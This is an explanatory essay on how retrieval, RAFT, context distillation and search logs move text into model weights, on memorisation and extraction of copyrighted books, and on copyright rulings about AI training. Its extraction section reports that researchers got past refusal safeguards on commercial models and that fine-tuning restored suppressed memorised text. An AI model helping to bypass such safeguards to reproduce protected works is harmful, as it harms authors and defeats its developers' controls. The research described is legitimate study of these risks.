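The team fine-tuned a version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, with 7 billion weights. On questions that draw on Wikipedia, it scored 35.3 with RAFT, compared with 4.4 when it was fine-tuned on questions and answers alone and given documents only at the test. On questions about calling software from the Hugging Face library, it scored 74.0 with RAFT and 42.6 without. But on a similar test for another library, Torch Hub, RAFT scored 84.95, and the model fine-tuned without documents scored 84.94 with no documents at the test. That model must have had most of the answers in its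 weights, from fine-tuning or pretraining.

The gradient partly shows whether RAFT teaches a model the skill of using sources or the facts in them. In the worked training step, the push on the correct token's score was its probability minus 1. With the footbridge story in the context, the model might already give "March" a probability of 0.9, so the push is −0.1. Without the story, the probability might be 0.2 and the push −0.8, eight times as strong, and the model can lower its loss only by storing the date in its weights. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that leaving out the golden document compels the model to memorise answers. They got the best results with the golden document in anywhere from 40% to 100% of the examples, depending on the questions. At 100%, training mostly teaches the skill, while at 40% much of the push goes into storing facts.

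Even at 100%, training rewards the model for reproducing the Courier's wording exactly, because the quotation is part of the answer. The scores also can't separate skill at using documents from knowledge of these particular ones, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately tested on the same collection they trained on.

Later work is divided on how to describe the method. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), which studies models that carry out multi-step tasks, hypothesises that retrieval during fine-tuning makes a model rely on the retrieved material instead of memorising its targets. *Retrieval-Guided Fine-Tuning as Noisy Estimation* (2026) describes the method as forcing the weights to adapt to the retrieved data. Both can be right, depending on how often the context contains the answer. In the reactor-exam version, the developers always supply retrieved passages, but the reference answers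 were not written to match them, so a model may still have to learn facts that its context lacks.

Permission to retrieve a story doesn't cover using it for RAFT (retrieval-augmented fine-tuning). The developer uses the story to set weights that the model will also use to answer other questions, and can't take it out afterward. This is true even though the purpose of RAFT is to improve retrieval.

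### Distillation from a model that has the document

RAFT puts the Courier's sentences in the training file, but distillation can move the story into a model's weights even when the training set contains none of those sentences.

In the arrangement that *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) set out, as with cartridges, the teacher has a text in its context and the student is the same model without it. But here training adjusts the student's weights instead of a cache. With the footbridge story as the text, the loss is:

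L = KL( p(answer | story, question; θ) ‖ p(answer | question; θ′) )

In the cartridge loss, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the gap between teacher and student. The teacher's weights θ stay fixed, while the student's weights θ′ start equal to θ and change during training.

To apply it, the developer puts the story into the teacher's context and has a model write questions about it, such as "Can I walk over the footbridge at Easter?" The teacher answers that the council is closing the bridge on 3 March, and the software records the teacher's probabilities for every token. The developer can then delete the story and train the student to match those probabilities when given only the question.

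*Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) explains that the answer's words show a student model only which token the teacher chose, while the recorded probabilities also show the probability the teacher assigned to every alternative. When Charakorn and colleagues trained their hypernetwork on the words alone, its score on short passages fell from 0.819 to 0.763, measured as a share of the score with the passage in the context.

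They also used 100 short passages to measure how much of a document's content distillation transfers to the model. The table gives scores on the same scale, where a model that has never seen the passage gets roughly 0.2.

| Method | Time per passage | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation with 20 generated questions | 2 minutes | 0.51 |
| Distillation with 50 generated questions | 5 minutes | 0.60 |
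| Distillation with 100 generated questions | 10.5 minutes | 0.65 |
| Distillation on the test question itself | 9 seconds | 0.99 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 0.1 seconds | 0.87 |

Distillation on the test question works almost perfectly, so the method can transfer a fact if a practice question touches on it. Scores are lower when the practice questions miss the tested facts, and they rise as the developer adds questions. Charakorn and colleagues expect that ordinary distillation would outperform their own method with hundreds or thousands of questions. Training on that many would take a modest amount of computing for a 1,000-token article.

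The student's accuracy also depends on the teacher's context. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), students reached 75% accuracy when the teacher had only the article and 89% when it also had a worked answer. In that experiment, the student wrote the practice answers and the teacher corrected them. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested this approach on two sets of questions about documents and found that it worked consistently less well than letting the teacher write the answers. It was least efficient where the document added information the student couldn't have guessed. For example, if the correct month is March, a student that guesses evenly among the months would write it in one answer out of twelve, and in the other eleven, everything after the month would follow from a wrong date. The paper's remedy is to let the teacher take over where the two models disagree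 most.

Whether the training set contains sentences from the source depends on the training method. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) uses text from the document itself instead of generated questions. *Training Plug-n-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation* (2025) offers one version that uses chunks of the document and another that uses synthetic data, and stores the result in a separate module. A publisher that inspected the training files would find its article in some cases and not in others, though the student model is trained for the same purpose in all of them.

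Distillation is therefore the hardest case for the Courier's permission. While the story is in use, the procedure looks like retrieval, because a model with fixed weights is answering questions about an article in its context. The step that changes the weights doesn't use the article itself. A company could truthfully say that it had retrieved the story and had not trained on its text. Yet the student can give the closure date for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the model, without linking to the Courier or visiting its site again. Permission to retrieve covers this only if it extends to questions that no reader asked. The Courier didn't agree to that use if it only allowed its story to be fetched when a user wants to know about the bridge.

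### Search logs as training data

A chatbot with a search tool produces all the data required for distillation as a by-product of normal use. Each conversation leaves a log of the user's question, the model's search requests, the retrieved passages and the final answer.

Developers also produce such logs on purpose, to teach a model to search. The model attempts a question, searches any number of times, and receives a reward if its final answer is right. *ZeroSearch* (2025) put the cost of about 64,000 Google queries for this kind of training at $586.70, and proposed replacing the search engine with a model that writes imitation results. A developer who uses a real search engine may fetch the footbridge story thousands of times with no reader involved.

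What the model learns from a log depends on the loss mask, which marks each token 1 if it counts in the loss and 0 if it doesn't. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, assigns 1 to the model's own reasoning, search requests and final answer, and 0 to retrieved passages. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) explains that the model should learn when and how to search, and that practice at generating other people's web pages is a distraction. *ZeroSearch* tested masking retrieved text on seven sets of questions. The average score was 36.1 with the mask and 34.5 without it, and training was less stable without it.

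Developers therefore have their own reason to keep the Courier's sentences out of the loss, although a gain of 1.6 points doesn't guarantee that they will. They can also include them by accident. *What Broke & Why* calls masking mistakes a recurring trap. A single wrong setting would train the model to predict the footbridge story token by token, as in pretraining.

A correct mask keeps the story's sentences out of the loss, but not its facts. In *R-Search* (2025), the model writes down evidence from the retrieved documents before it answers. The developers mask the documents but train on the evidence, so the model practises restating what the documents contain. The final answer, which always counts in the loss, also gives the closure date.

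As with RAFT, the effect of training depends on whether the passages stay in the context. If they do, the model already assigns the date a high probability, and training mainly teaches it to use its sources. If the developer removes them, perhaps to save computing, and trains on the question and answer alone, the result is distillation without the recorded probabilities. Some logs never contained the passages in readable form. Anthropic's search tool encrypts page text for outside developers, so their logs show the answer and short quotations but not the article.

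A chatbot's terms of use can settle whether the company may train on its users' conversations, but the Courier is not a party to those terms, and a user can't give away rights in the Courier's article. The Courier's robots.txt doesn't help much either. It disallows the training crawler but allows the search crawler that fetched the story, and it has no instruction about answers that a model later writes from the story. To respect the Courier's refusal, the company would have to know which pages went into each saved answer and which of their owners had refused training. A retrieval system that prints links already records which pages it used.

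## Models that reproduce their training text

All these methods put text into a model's weights, and the model sometimes reproduces it word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with about 70 billion weights, the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The model wrote out nearly the whole 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It ran no search, and its context held only those opening words and what it had just written. Getting a long text from a short query in this way is very like retrieval, with the weights as the store.

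The lead researcher, Cooper, later defined the terms more carefully in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026). Memorisation means that a model's weights hold a piece of training text in some form, and extraction means that the text appears in the model's output. Extraction requires memorisation, but a model can also hold text that no known prompt brings out. Nobody can read a book directly from the weights, so researchers mostly measure memorisation by trying to extract the text.

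### How researchers measure memorisation

The standard test takes 100 consecutive tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50, and works out how likely it is to continue with exactly the other 50. That probability is the product of 50 smaller ones, each for one token given all the tokens before it:

p = p(x₅₁) · p(x₅₂) · … · p(x₁₀₀)

Suppose the model gives every token in a 50-token passage of the footbridge story a probability of 0.99. Then p is 0.99⁵⁰, so the model reproduces the passage in about six attempts out of ten. If each token has a probability of 0.9, p falls to 0.5%. At 0.5 per token, which would still be good prediction, p is about one in a quadrillion. The model is therefore likely to reproduce a passage of this length only if it gives each token a probability close to 1.

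The test does not require the model to generate any text. Software runs the passage through the model and reads off the probability of each token, as in training. The probability of a 50-token passage is then p = e^(−50L), where L is the average training loss per token. A loss of 0.01 gives a probability of about 0.6. Training has pushed the loss on memorised text almost to zero.

These figures apply when the software picks each token at random according to its probability. If it always picks the most likely token instead, it produces both the passage at 0.99 and the one at 0.9 every time.

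Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if the model's probability of generating it was at least 0.1%, an average of about 0.87 per token. To check whether such probabilities could arise by chance, they ran the test on books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended. In one of these novels, excluding the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage had a probability as high as one in a quadrillion.

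Without a control of this kind, a test can mistake copying from the prompt for memorisation. If the prompt contains a passage and asks the model to repeat it, capable models repeat text from outside their training data about as reliably as text from inside it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives this example and therefore sets its threshold by the probabilities that a model gives to comparable text it never trained on. Cooper puts the accepted minimum length for a match at 50 tokens, about 37 words, because shorter matches can be coincidence.

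Exact matching also misses many near-verbatim copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) counts continuations that differ from the original by a few small edits. For one passage, the measured probability of the exact text was zero, but the probability of a version within five edits, which a reader would hardly distinguish from the original, was 0.86.

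### Famous books, obscure books and the share of text affected

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta, among others, used for training. They moved the 100-token window along each book ten characters at a time and recorded how much of the book was in extractable passages. The table shows the results for two novels at two probability levels. One of the novels, *Sandman Slim*, is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

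| Model | Book | Share of the book extractable with p of at least 1% | Share extractable with p of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% |

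All three models trained on both books, so a text's presence in the training data doesn't determine whether a model can reproduce it. Llama 3.1 70B also memorised all of George Orwell's *1984*, but the figure for most of the 200 books was under 2%, even for this model.

Duplication explains part of the contrast. In the miniature training step, one pass over "The council voted to close the bridge" raised the probability of "bridge" from 0.2 to 0.36. Repeating the step raises it to 0.51, then 0.63, and to 0.99 after about a hundred repeats. Fans quote famous books and websites repost them, so a crawl collects many copies of the same sentences. The effect of duplication appears on its own in Phi 4, a Microsoft model that did not train on whole copyrighted books. In Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it could complete only widely copied quotations, such as lines from the King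 James Bible and a Barack Obama speech.

But duplication on the web can't fully explain memorisation. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 3.9% and 5.8% for similarly sized models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Newer Llama models also tend to memorise more than older ones of the same size. Developers' choices evidently matter, including how thoroughly they remove duplicates, but Cooper and colleagues say nobody fully understands why a model memorises some texts and not others.

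A footbridge story that appears on one small site and passes through a filter for near-copies is therefore unlikely to be stored in the weights word for word, though a council press release that fifty sites reprinted has a better chance. Models can reproduce some news text. Cooper points to earlier experiments that extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles from a fine-tuned ChatGPT.

The best available figure for the overall share comes from random samples of Books3, of which Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6%. Both sides in court can use this number, because more than 99% of the samples did not count as memorised, but if the rate holds across the collection, the model can reproduce roughly 1,200 books' worth of text. The figure is low in one respect, because it counts only exact matches after a 50-token prompt. With an 800-token prompt, the extractable share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*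 rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. It is high in another respect, because Llama 3.1 70B memorised more than nearly all the other models in the study. No comparable figure exists for the leading commercial models, whose developers don't publish their training data.

### Commercial models and their filters

AI companies reply that memorisation is rare and that their products block memorised output anyway. The evidence supports the first claim for most texts. The second depends on further training that teaches a model to decline requests for such output, and on filters that check what the model writes before the user sees it.

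Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested these safeguards on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They measured how much of a book each model wrote out, counting only long, nearly exact stretches. For *Harry Potter*, they recovered 95.8% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A plain request was enough for Gemini and Grok. The researchers had to get past the safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 still stopped after the first chapter. They chose mainly books that Llama was known to have memorised, so the sample leans towards the worst cases, but most experiments on the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Companies have since replaced these models, and the results don't carry over to their successors.

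Fine-tuning can undo some of the protection. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned three commercial models on novels and reported that they then reproduced up to 85–90% of other copyrighted books. Cooper considers that figure invalid because it counts every matching run of five words and the prompts described each passage closely enough to supply some of the words. A later version of the paper breaks the matches down by length. In tests on authors whose books were not in the fine-tuning data, 77% of the matched words were in runs of fewer than ten words and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. There were large exceptions, such as *Coraline*, where long runs covered 69% of the book.

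Meta published two versions of Llama 3.1 405B, one straight from pretraining and one further trained to follow instructions. Liu and colleagues also tested both. The pretrained version reproduced runs of up to 2,680 words, far too long to be chance, and the instruction-trained version reproduced much less. When the researchers fine-tuned the instruction-trained version on one novelist's books, most of the text from the other books came back. The fine-tuning data didn't contain those books, so their text must have stayed in the weights through the instruction training.

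Filtering a model's output doesn't change its weights. Google's filter for Gemini sometimes returns an empty answer with a notice giving the book's title and the position of the matching text. Liu and colleagues infer that Google keeps copies of these books in the systems that serve its model. The filter must have something to compare the output with, although coded fingerprints of each passage might be enough. This reference data is a second store, outside the model, and unlike the weights it can be used to identify the source of the text.

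Such a filter stops a listed work from reaching the user in recognisable form. It can't protect a work that isn't on the list, such as the footbridge story, and one that looks only for exact matches would let through a copy with a word changed. It also runs on the company's servers, so anyone who downloads an open model uses the weights without it. Filters still matter legally. In *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, two American rulings that found training on books to be fair use, the judges noted that the authors had not shown substantial copying in the models' output. But a court may also ask whether the model itself contains the text, and a filter on the output doesn't change that.

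### GEMA v OpenAI

The Munich Regional Court answered that question on 11 November 2025. GEMA, which manages music rights for songwriters and publishers in Germany, had sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. PwC's *LG München* explains that the judges compared the lyrics in the training data with the chatbot's output and ruled out chance because of the lyrics' length and complexity. The researchers also reason that if a model outputs a long, distinctive text that was not in the prompt, the text must be in the weights.

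According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court then held that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that this was a reproduction under German copyright law even though the copy consisted of weights rather than words. It also held that the lyrics in the output were further reproductions, and that OpenAI was responsible for them although users had typed the prompts.

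OpenAI relied on the text and data mining (TDM) exception, the European rule that permits copying for automated analysis. According to lecture slides by Förster (2026), a law professor, the court divided the process into steps. It held that the exception covers preparing the text for analysis, such as by splitting it into tokens, but not memorisation, because the model then contains the work itself and not only information about it. On this reading, a developer can't know whether the exception covers everything it did until it has trained the model and tested what the weights contain.

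The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics, both in the model and in its output, or face fines of up to €250,000. OpenAI must also disclose its related revenue and pay damages. A filter could satisfy the part of the order about output, but the part about the model is harder to satisfy. The judges accepted that developers can't easily remove training data from a model, but left OpenAI to solve the problem. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests filters, licences and retraining of future versions.

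OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). The appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, when the same Munich court ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, whose AI generates music. Under the ruling, Suno may not copy certain songs or train on them without permission, the music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026). That judgment isn't final either.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

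On 4 November 2025, a week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached what looks like the opposite answer. The picture agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. By the end of the trial, Getty's remaining copyright claim was that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the United Kingdom. The judge accepted that a model can be an "article" covered by the statute, as the law firm CMS notes. But she found that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and were purely the product of patterns learned in training.

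The two courts ruled on different facts, however. Getty never argued that Stable Diffusion stored its pictures, according to William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. It argued that the weights were an infringing copy, whatever they contained, because making them would have infringed copyright. The judge therefore did not have to consider evidence like the Munich lyrics. Liu and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, think the London court might well have found infringement if Getty had shown that the weights stored copies.

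Such a finding would have legal effects outside the country where the model was trained. A developer may train in a country whose law permits it, but if the weights contain a book, each copy of the model in any country is also a copy of the book. Cooper and colleagues point out that if Llama 3.1 70B were downloaded a million times, this could count as a million distributions of *Harry Potter*. On the same evidence, Kadrey would have almost no grounds for complaint about *Sandman Slim*. They therefore consider class actions, which need claims with shared facts, a poor fit for memorisation.

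The judge gave Getty permission to appeal. In the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, she wrote that "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on the meaning of "infringing copy". Getty was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty's reading prevails, memorisation will matter much less in Britain. The Courier could then object to a model whose making would have infringed its copyright, even if the model couldn't reproduce any sentence about the footbridge.

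## Fair use and the argument from non-expressive use

In the United States, a developer can admit that it copied the footbridge story and still win in court if the copying was fair use. The developer has to prove this, and the judge weighs four factors that Congress wrote into the Copyright Act:

- The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Judges mainly ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of the one the work already serves.
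- The nature of the work. A novel gets more protection than a news report.
- The amount the copier took, compared with what the purpose required.
- The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

There is no formula for combining the fair use factors. Under these factors, AI companies argue mainly that training is transformative and that it is a non-expressive use. The second argument bears most directly on the difference between training and retrieval.

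### The argument

Matthew Sag, an American law professor, set out the idea in a 2009 article, *Copyright and Copy-Reliant Technology*. Non-expressive use is copying a work without conveying its original expression to any reader. The argument for allowing it goes like this:

1. Copyright protects original expression. In the footbridge story it covers the reporter's wording, but not the fact that the bridge closes on 3 March.
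2. The law protects that wording so that the author can control, and charge for, its communication to the public.
3. Some copies communicate nothing to anyone, because only software ever processes them.
4. Such a copy can't replace the original for any reader, so it doesn't harm the interest that copyright protects, and the law should allow it.

The argument's weak point is its claim that copyright is only about communication. The Copyright Act gives authors the exclusive right to make copies, whether or not anyone reads them. Even the court that decided *Sega v. Accolade*, the earliest of the cases below, reaffirmed that an intermediate copy can infringe when the end product doesn't. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California points this out in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. So a developer has to use the argument within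 a fair use defence, to explain why copying a whole text was reasonable and didn't harm the market, and can't use it to show that no defence was needed.

### Four cases from before chatbots

In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the games company Accolade bought Sega's cartridges and copied the code on them to find out how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The appeals court found fair use because Accolade copied the code only to learn the requirements for compatibility. Accolade's customers received its own games, though these competed with Sega's.

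*A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009) concerned a plagiarism checker that stored students' essays and compared new essays with them. The company kept complete copies indefinitely, and its system depended on the students' exact wording. The appeals court held that this was fair use too. The checker's purpose was to detect matches, and nobody used it to read essays.

In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), university libraries had scanned their books in full and built a search tool on the scans. The tool showed users which pages contained a word, and how often, but displayed none of the text, which makes it a clear example of non-expressive use.

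*Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) dealt with a similar search engine, Google Books, that also displayed snippets of about an eighth of a page. The snippets convey expression, so the non-expressive argument covers Google's index but not the snippets themselves. Google won on the snippets because they helped people find out about a book, and because it limited them so tightly that nobody could use them to read the book. The appeals court said the case tested the boundaries of fair use. The court measured the amount factor mainly by how much text the public could see, rather than how much Google had copied.

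None of these cases involved changing a model's weights. HathiTrust and Google Books concerned retrieval systems, with an index, a query and a result. AI companies now cite them to defend training, but their facts are closer to a search engine looking up the footbridge story than to training a model.

### Applying it to training

The copies that a developer makes for training seem to fit the argument well, because ordinarily nobody reads them. A user who later learns from the model when the bridge closes has learned a fact that the Courier doesn't own.

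Sag applied his theory to chatbots in *Copyright Safety for Generative AI* (2023). He concluded that training is normally non-expressive, but that the argument weakens when a model memorises and reproduces particular works. The strength of the defence therefore depends on the work and the model. With Llama 3.1 70B, it is strong for *Sandman Slim*, which the model has hardly memorised, and much weaker for *Harry Potter*.

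Companies often conflate the two arguments, though a court can accept either without the other. A Google policy paper from June 2026 calls training a "transformative, non-expressive use" and compares it to an art student walking through a gallery, according to PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* (2026). But an art student goes to a gallery to take in the expression. The comparison therefore supports the transformation argument, that learning from other people's expression is legitimate, but not the argument that training involves no expression.

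### Bartz v. Anthropic

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. It later spent many millions of dollars on printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Both sets went into a permanent central library, from which engineers chose books to train the models behind Claude. Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued. On 23 June 2025, Alsup ruled on each use separately:

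- Training the models was fair use.
- Scanning the purchased books was fair use, because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had paid for, and the company didn't pass the scans on.
- Keeping a library of pirated books was not fair use, whatever Anthropic later did with some of them.

Alsup based his ruling on training mainly on his finding that the use was transformative, "spectacularly so". He compared it to people reading books, remembering them and then writing something new, and wrote that it would be unthinkable to make people pay each time they recall a book or draw on it. He reached this finding even though he accepted, for the purposes of the decision, that Anthropic chose the authors' books for the quality of their writing and that the models memorised them almost word for word. His reasoning applies even if the use is expressive, since people who learn to write from novels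 learn from the expression.

The non-expressive argument appears in the analysis of the amount factor. Anthropic had copied entire books, which normally counts against fair use. Following Google Books, Judge Alsup asked how much of the text had become accessible to the public. The authors had not claimed that any had, and Anthropic filtered the models' outputs before they reached users. If infringing text had reached users, he wrote, the authors "would have a different case". Memorisation in the weights decided the Munich lyrics case against OpenAI, but it made no difference here because none of the text had reached users.

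On the market factor, the authors argued that Claude would produce an explosion of competing books. Alsup assumed that it would but found this irrelevant, because teaching schoolchildren to write well would also produce competing books, and copyright doesn't protect authors from competition. He also held that the authors had no right to a market for training licences.

Anthropic settled the only claim left for trial, which concerned the pirated library. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the settlement was for $1.5 billion and was approved in July 2026. Because of the settlement, no appeals court has reviewed Alsup's reasoning on training.

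### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, which thirteen authors had sued over the training of its Llama models. Meta too had taken books from pirate sites, known as shadow libraries. Loeb & Loeb's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) reports that Chhabria found both the downloading and the training to be fair use. He treated the download as a step towards training and judged it by that purpose. Alsup had treated Anthropic's library as a separate use, because the company kept books it had decided never to train on. The judges had different evidence before them, but they also reasoned differently. Alsup doubted that a company could ever justify downloading a book from a pirate site when it could have bought it.

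Chhabria also found training transformative, but he rejected the claim that it used only the non-expressive parts of the books. Meta had argued that its models learned statistics about word order, word choice and grammar. Chhabria answered that these are how people express their ideas. The output helped Meta, since tests in the case got its models to produce no more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books.

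Chhabria disagreed with Alsup most sharply about the market. A schoolchild who learns to write produces a few books at most, whereas one person with a language model can produce any number. Chhabria thought that this could dilute the market for human writing, even if none of the new books copied the old ones. Established writers might not notice, he wrote, but dilution could stop "the next Agatha Christie" from finding readers. The U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, explains that he considered such indirect substitution highly relevant but found that the plaintiffs had not properly raised it. Their complaint never mentioned it. Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case, but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors’ Revenge* quotes his prediction that plaintiffs with better evidence on market effects "will often win".

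That prediction didn't decide the case, so other judges can ignore it. But it describes a way for authors to win even if a model never reproduces any of their sentences, and the non-expressive argument doesn't rebut it.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first American appeals court to rule on fair use and AI training decided against the developer, Ross Intelligence. Ross made a search engine for lawyers. Users typed a question in ordinary language, and the system returned passages from about ten million court opinions, which are free of copyright, without writing any text of its own.

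To train Ross's retrieval system, a contractor produced about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters editors write for the company's search service, Westlaw. From these examples, the system got better at matching questions with passages. Ross thus used copyrighted text to train a retrieval system, and none of that text reached its users.

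Stephanos Bibas, the lower-court judge, left most of the dispute to a jury in 2023. In *Memorandum Opinion*, Bibas (2025) changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 headnotes. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, remarked that Ross was bankrupt by then and its technology was a niche product, so the ruling was mainly of interest for its implications for generative AI. On appeal, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), a digital rights group, filed a brief supporting Ross with library associations and the Internet Archive.

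On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which a company used a competitor's material for a very similar purpose. Ross argued that it had shown the headnotes to nobody. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court accepted that this was arguably a slight difference, but found that both companies ultimately used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. That made the use "minimally transformative, at best".

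The court also explained why the older cases didn't help Ross. Google Books could lead readers to buy the books it indexed, but Ross wanted to replace Westlaw, and some law firms did switch. The copying in *Sega* was necessary to reach the unprotected parts of the code, but Ross could have written its own questions from ten million free opinions. It used the headnotes because that was easier.

This is a serious setback for the non-expressive argument in its simple form. If it were enough that no reader sees the copied text, Ross should have won. Chatbot developers can reply that Ross competed directly with the company it copied from, while a general-purpose model has many uses, and that the court did not rule on generative AI. The ruling binds only federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the Virgin Islands. Still, a publisher could cite it against a chatbot developer. The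 Courier's purpose is to tell people in Aldermoor what the council has decided, and a company that trains a model to answer local news questions has a similar purpose.

The next major ruling may come from New York, where OpenAI and the publishers and authors suing it were arguing over fair use in October 2026. That court must follow HathiTrust and Google Books. Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues in a brief that a 2023 Supreme Court decision weakens the rulings that developers rely on. In that case, *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, Warhol had based a portrait of the musician Prince on a photograph, and a magazine could use either picture to illustrate an article about him. The Court held that this shared purpose weighed against fair use, even though the portrait had a new style. The brief also cites licensing deals, including one between the *New York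 Times* and Amazon, as evidence that a market for training data exists and that unlicensed training harms it.

### Does training take expression?

Critics say the label "non-expressive" misdescribes what a model learns. Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the Copyright Office, argues in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use* (2024) that developers copy works for their expressive content and that the models encode it. The Copyright Office took a similar view in its May 2025 report on training. It reasoned that a language model absorbs how writers choose and arrange words in sentences, paragraphs and whole documents, and that this is the essence of expression in language.

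The mechanics of training support them, because the loss formula doesn't separate facts from phrasing. When the miniature model learned to continue "The council voted to close the" with "bridge", a single weight update taught it something about both the council and the reporter's phrasing.

Defenders answer that HathiTrust's index and the plagiarism checker also needed every word, and that courts approved them because of their output. That is a good reply to the claim that using expression is enough to make copying unfair. The comparison with language models is weaker, because the index and the checker produced information *about* the works, while a language model produces more writing. The Copyright Office also rejected the comparison with human learning, because a person keeps only an imperfect impression of a book, whereas a developer makes perfect copies and trains a system that can write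 at a speed and scale no reader could match.

The critics are right that training uses expression, so "non-expressive" is accurate only if it refers to what readers receive. Two of the judges who have considered the question, Alsup and Chhabria, accepted that training used expression but still ruled for the developers.

### Does the model compete with what it learned from?

Benjamin Sobel raised this objection in *Artificial Intelligence's Fair Use Crisis* (2017), five years before ChatGPT. He argued that the older cases protected machines that analyse works without competing with them. A system that learns from people's expression in order to produce expression could take work away from those people, and a doctrine designed for search engines would then favour the company over the authors.

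The standard reply is that copyright has never protected anyone from lawful competition. The Courier can't stop a rival from reporting the footbridge closure in its own words, and Accolade's copying was fair use even though its games competed with Sega's. Chhabria answers that scale matters, because the market factor covers the effect of the use as a whole, and no rival of Sega's could release a million games in a week.

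The disagreement is about what counts as harm. If only sales lost to copies and near-copies count, the non-expressive argument covers most training, with memorisation as the exception. If sales lost to entirely new works count too, it doesn't matter whether any of an author's words reach a reader, and it matters little whether the competing writing came from a trained model or from one that had retrieved the author's articles. The Copyright Office accepts that this second kind of loss, market dilution, can count as harm, but the theory failed in *Kadrey* because there was too little evidence for it.

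### Where do facts end and style begin?

Even people who agree that copyright protects only expression must decide what counts as expression. "The bridge closes on 3 March" is a fact. A habit of opening council stories with an angry resident is a technique, which anyone may copy. But copyright can protect a reporter's selection and arrangement of facts, as well as a novelist's characters. The threshold for protection is also low. Westlaw's editors aim to keep headnotes under 800 characters and generally follow the court's own language, yet the Third Circuit found a "creative spark" in them.

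Courts are used to comparing two texts to see what the second took from the first. They can do this with a chatbot's answer, but it is much harder with a model's weights, since nobody can pick out the Courier's phrasing in them. This is another reason judges tend to look at the output, even when the dispute is about training.

### Whether expression reaches a reader

The argument from non-expressive use depends on whether anyone receives the copied expression, not on whether a model's weights changed. The table lists both facts and the result for each case.

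| Use | Did copied expression reach the public? | Did a model's weights change? | Fair use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sega's code, studied by Accolade | No, or almost none | No | Yes |
| HathiTrust's search tool | No | No | Yes |
| Google Books snippets | Yes, in small pieces | No | Yes |
| Training in *Bartz* | None alleged | Yes | Yes |
| Pirated library in *Bartz* | No | No | No |
| Training in *Kadrey* | No substantial amount | Yes | Yes |
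| Training in *Ross* | No | Yes | No |

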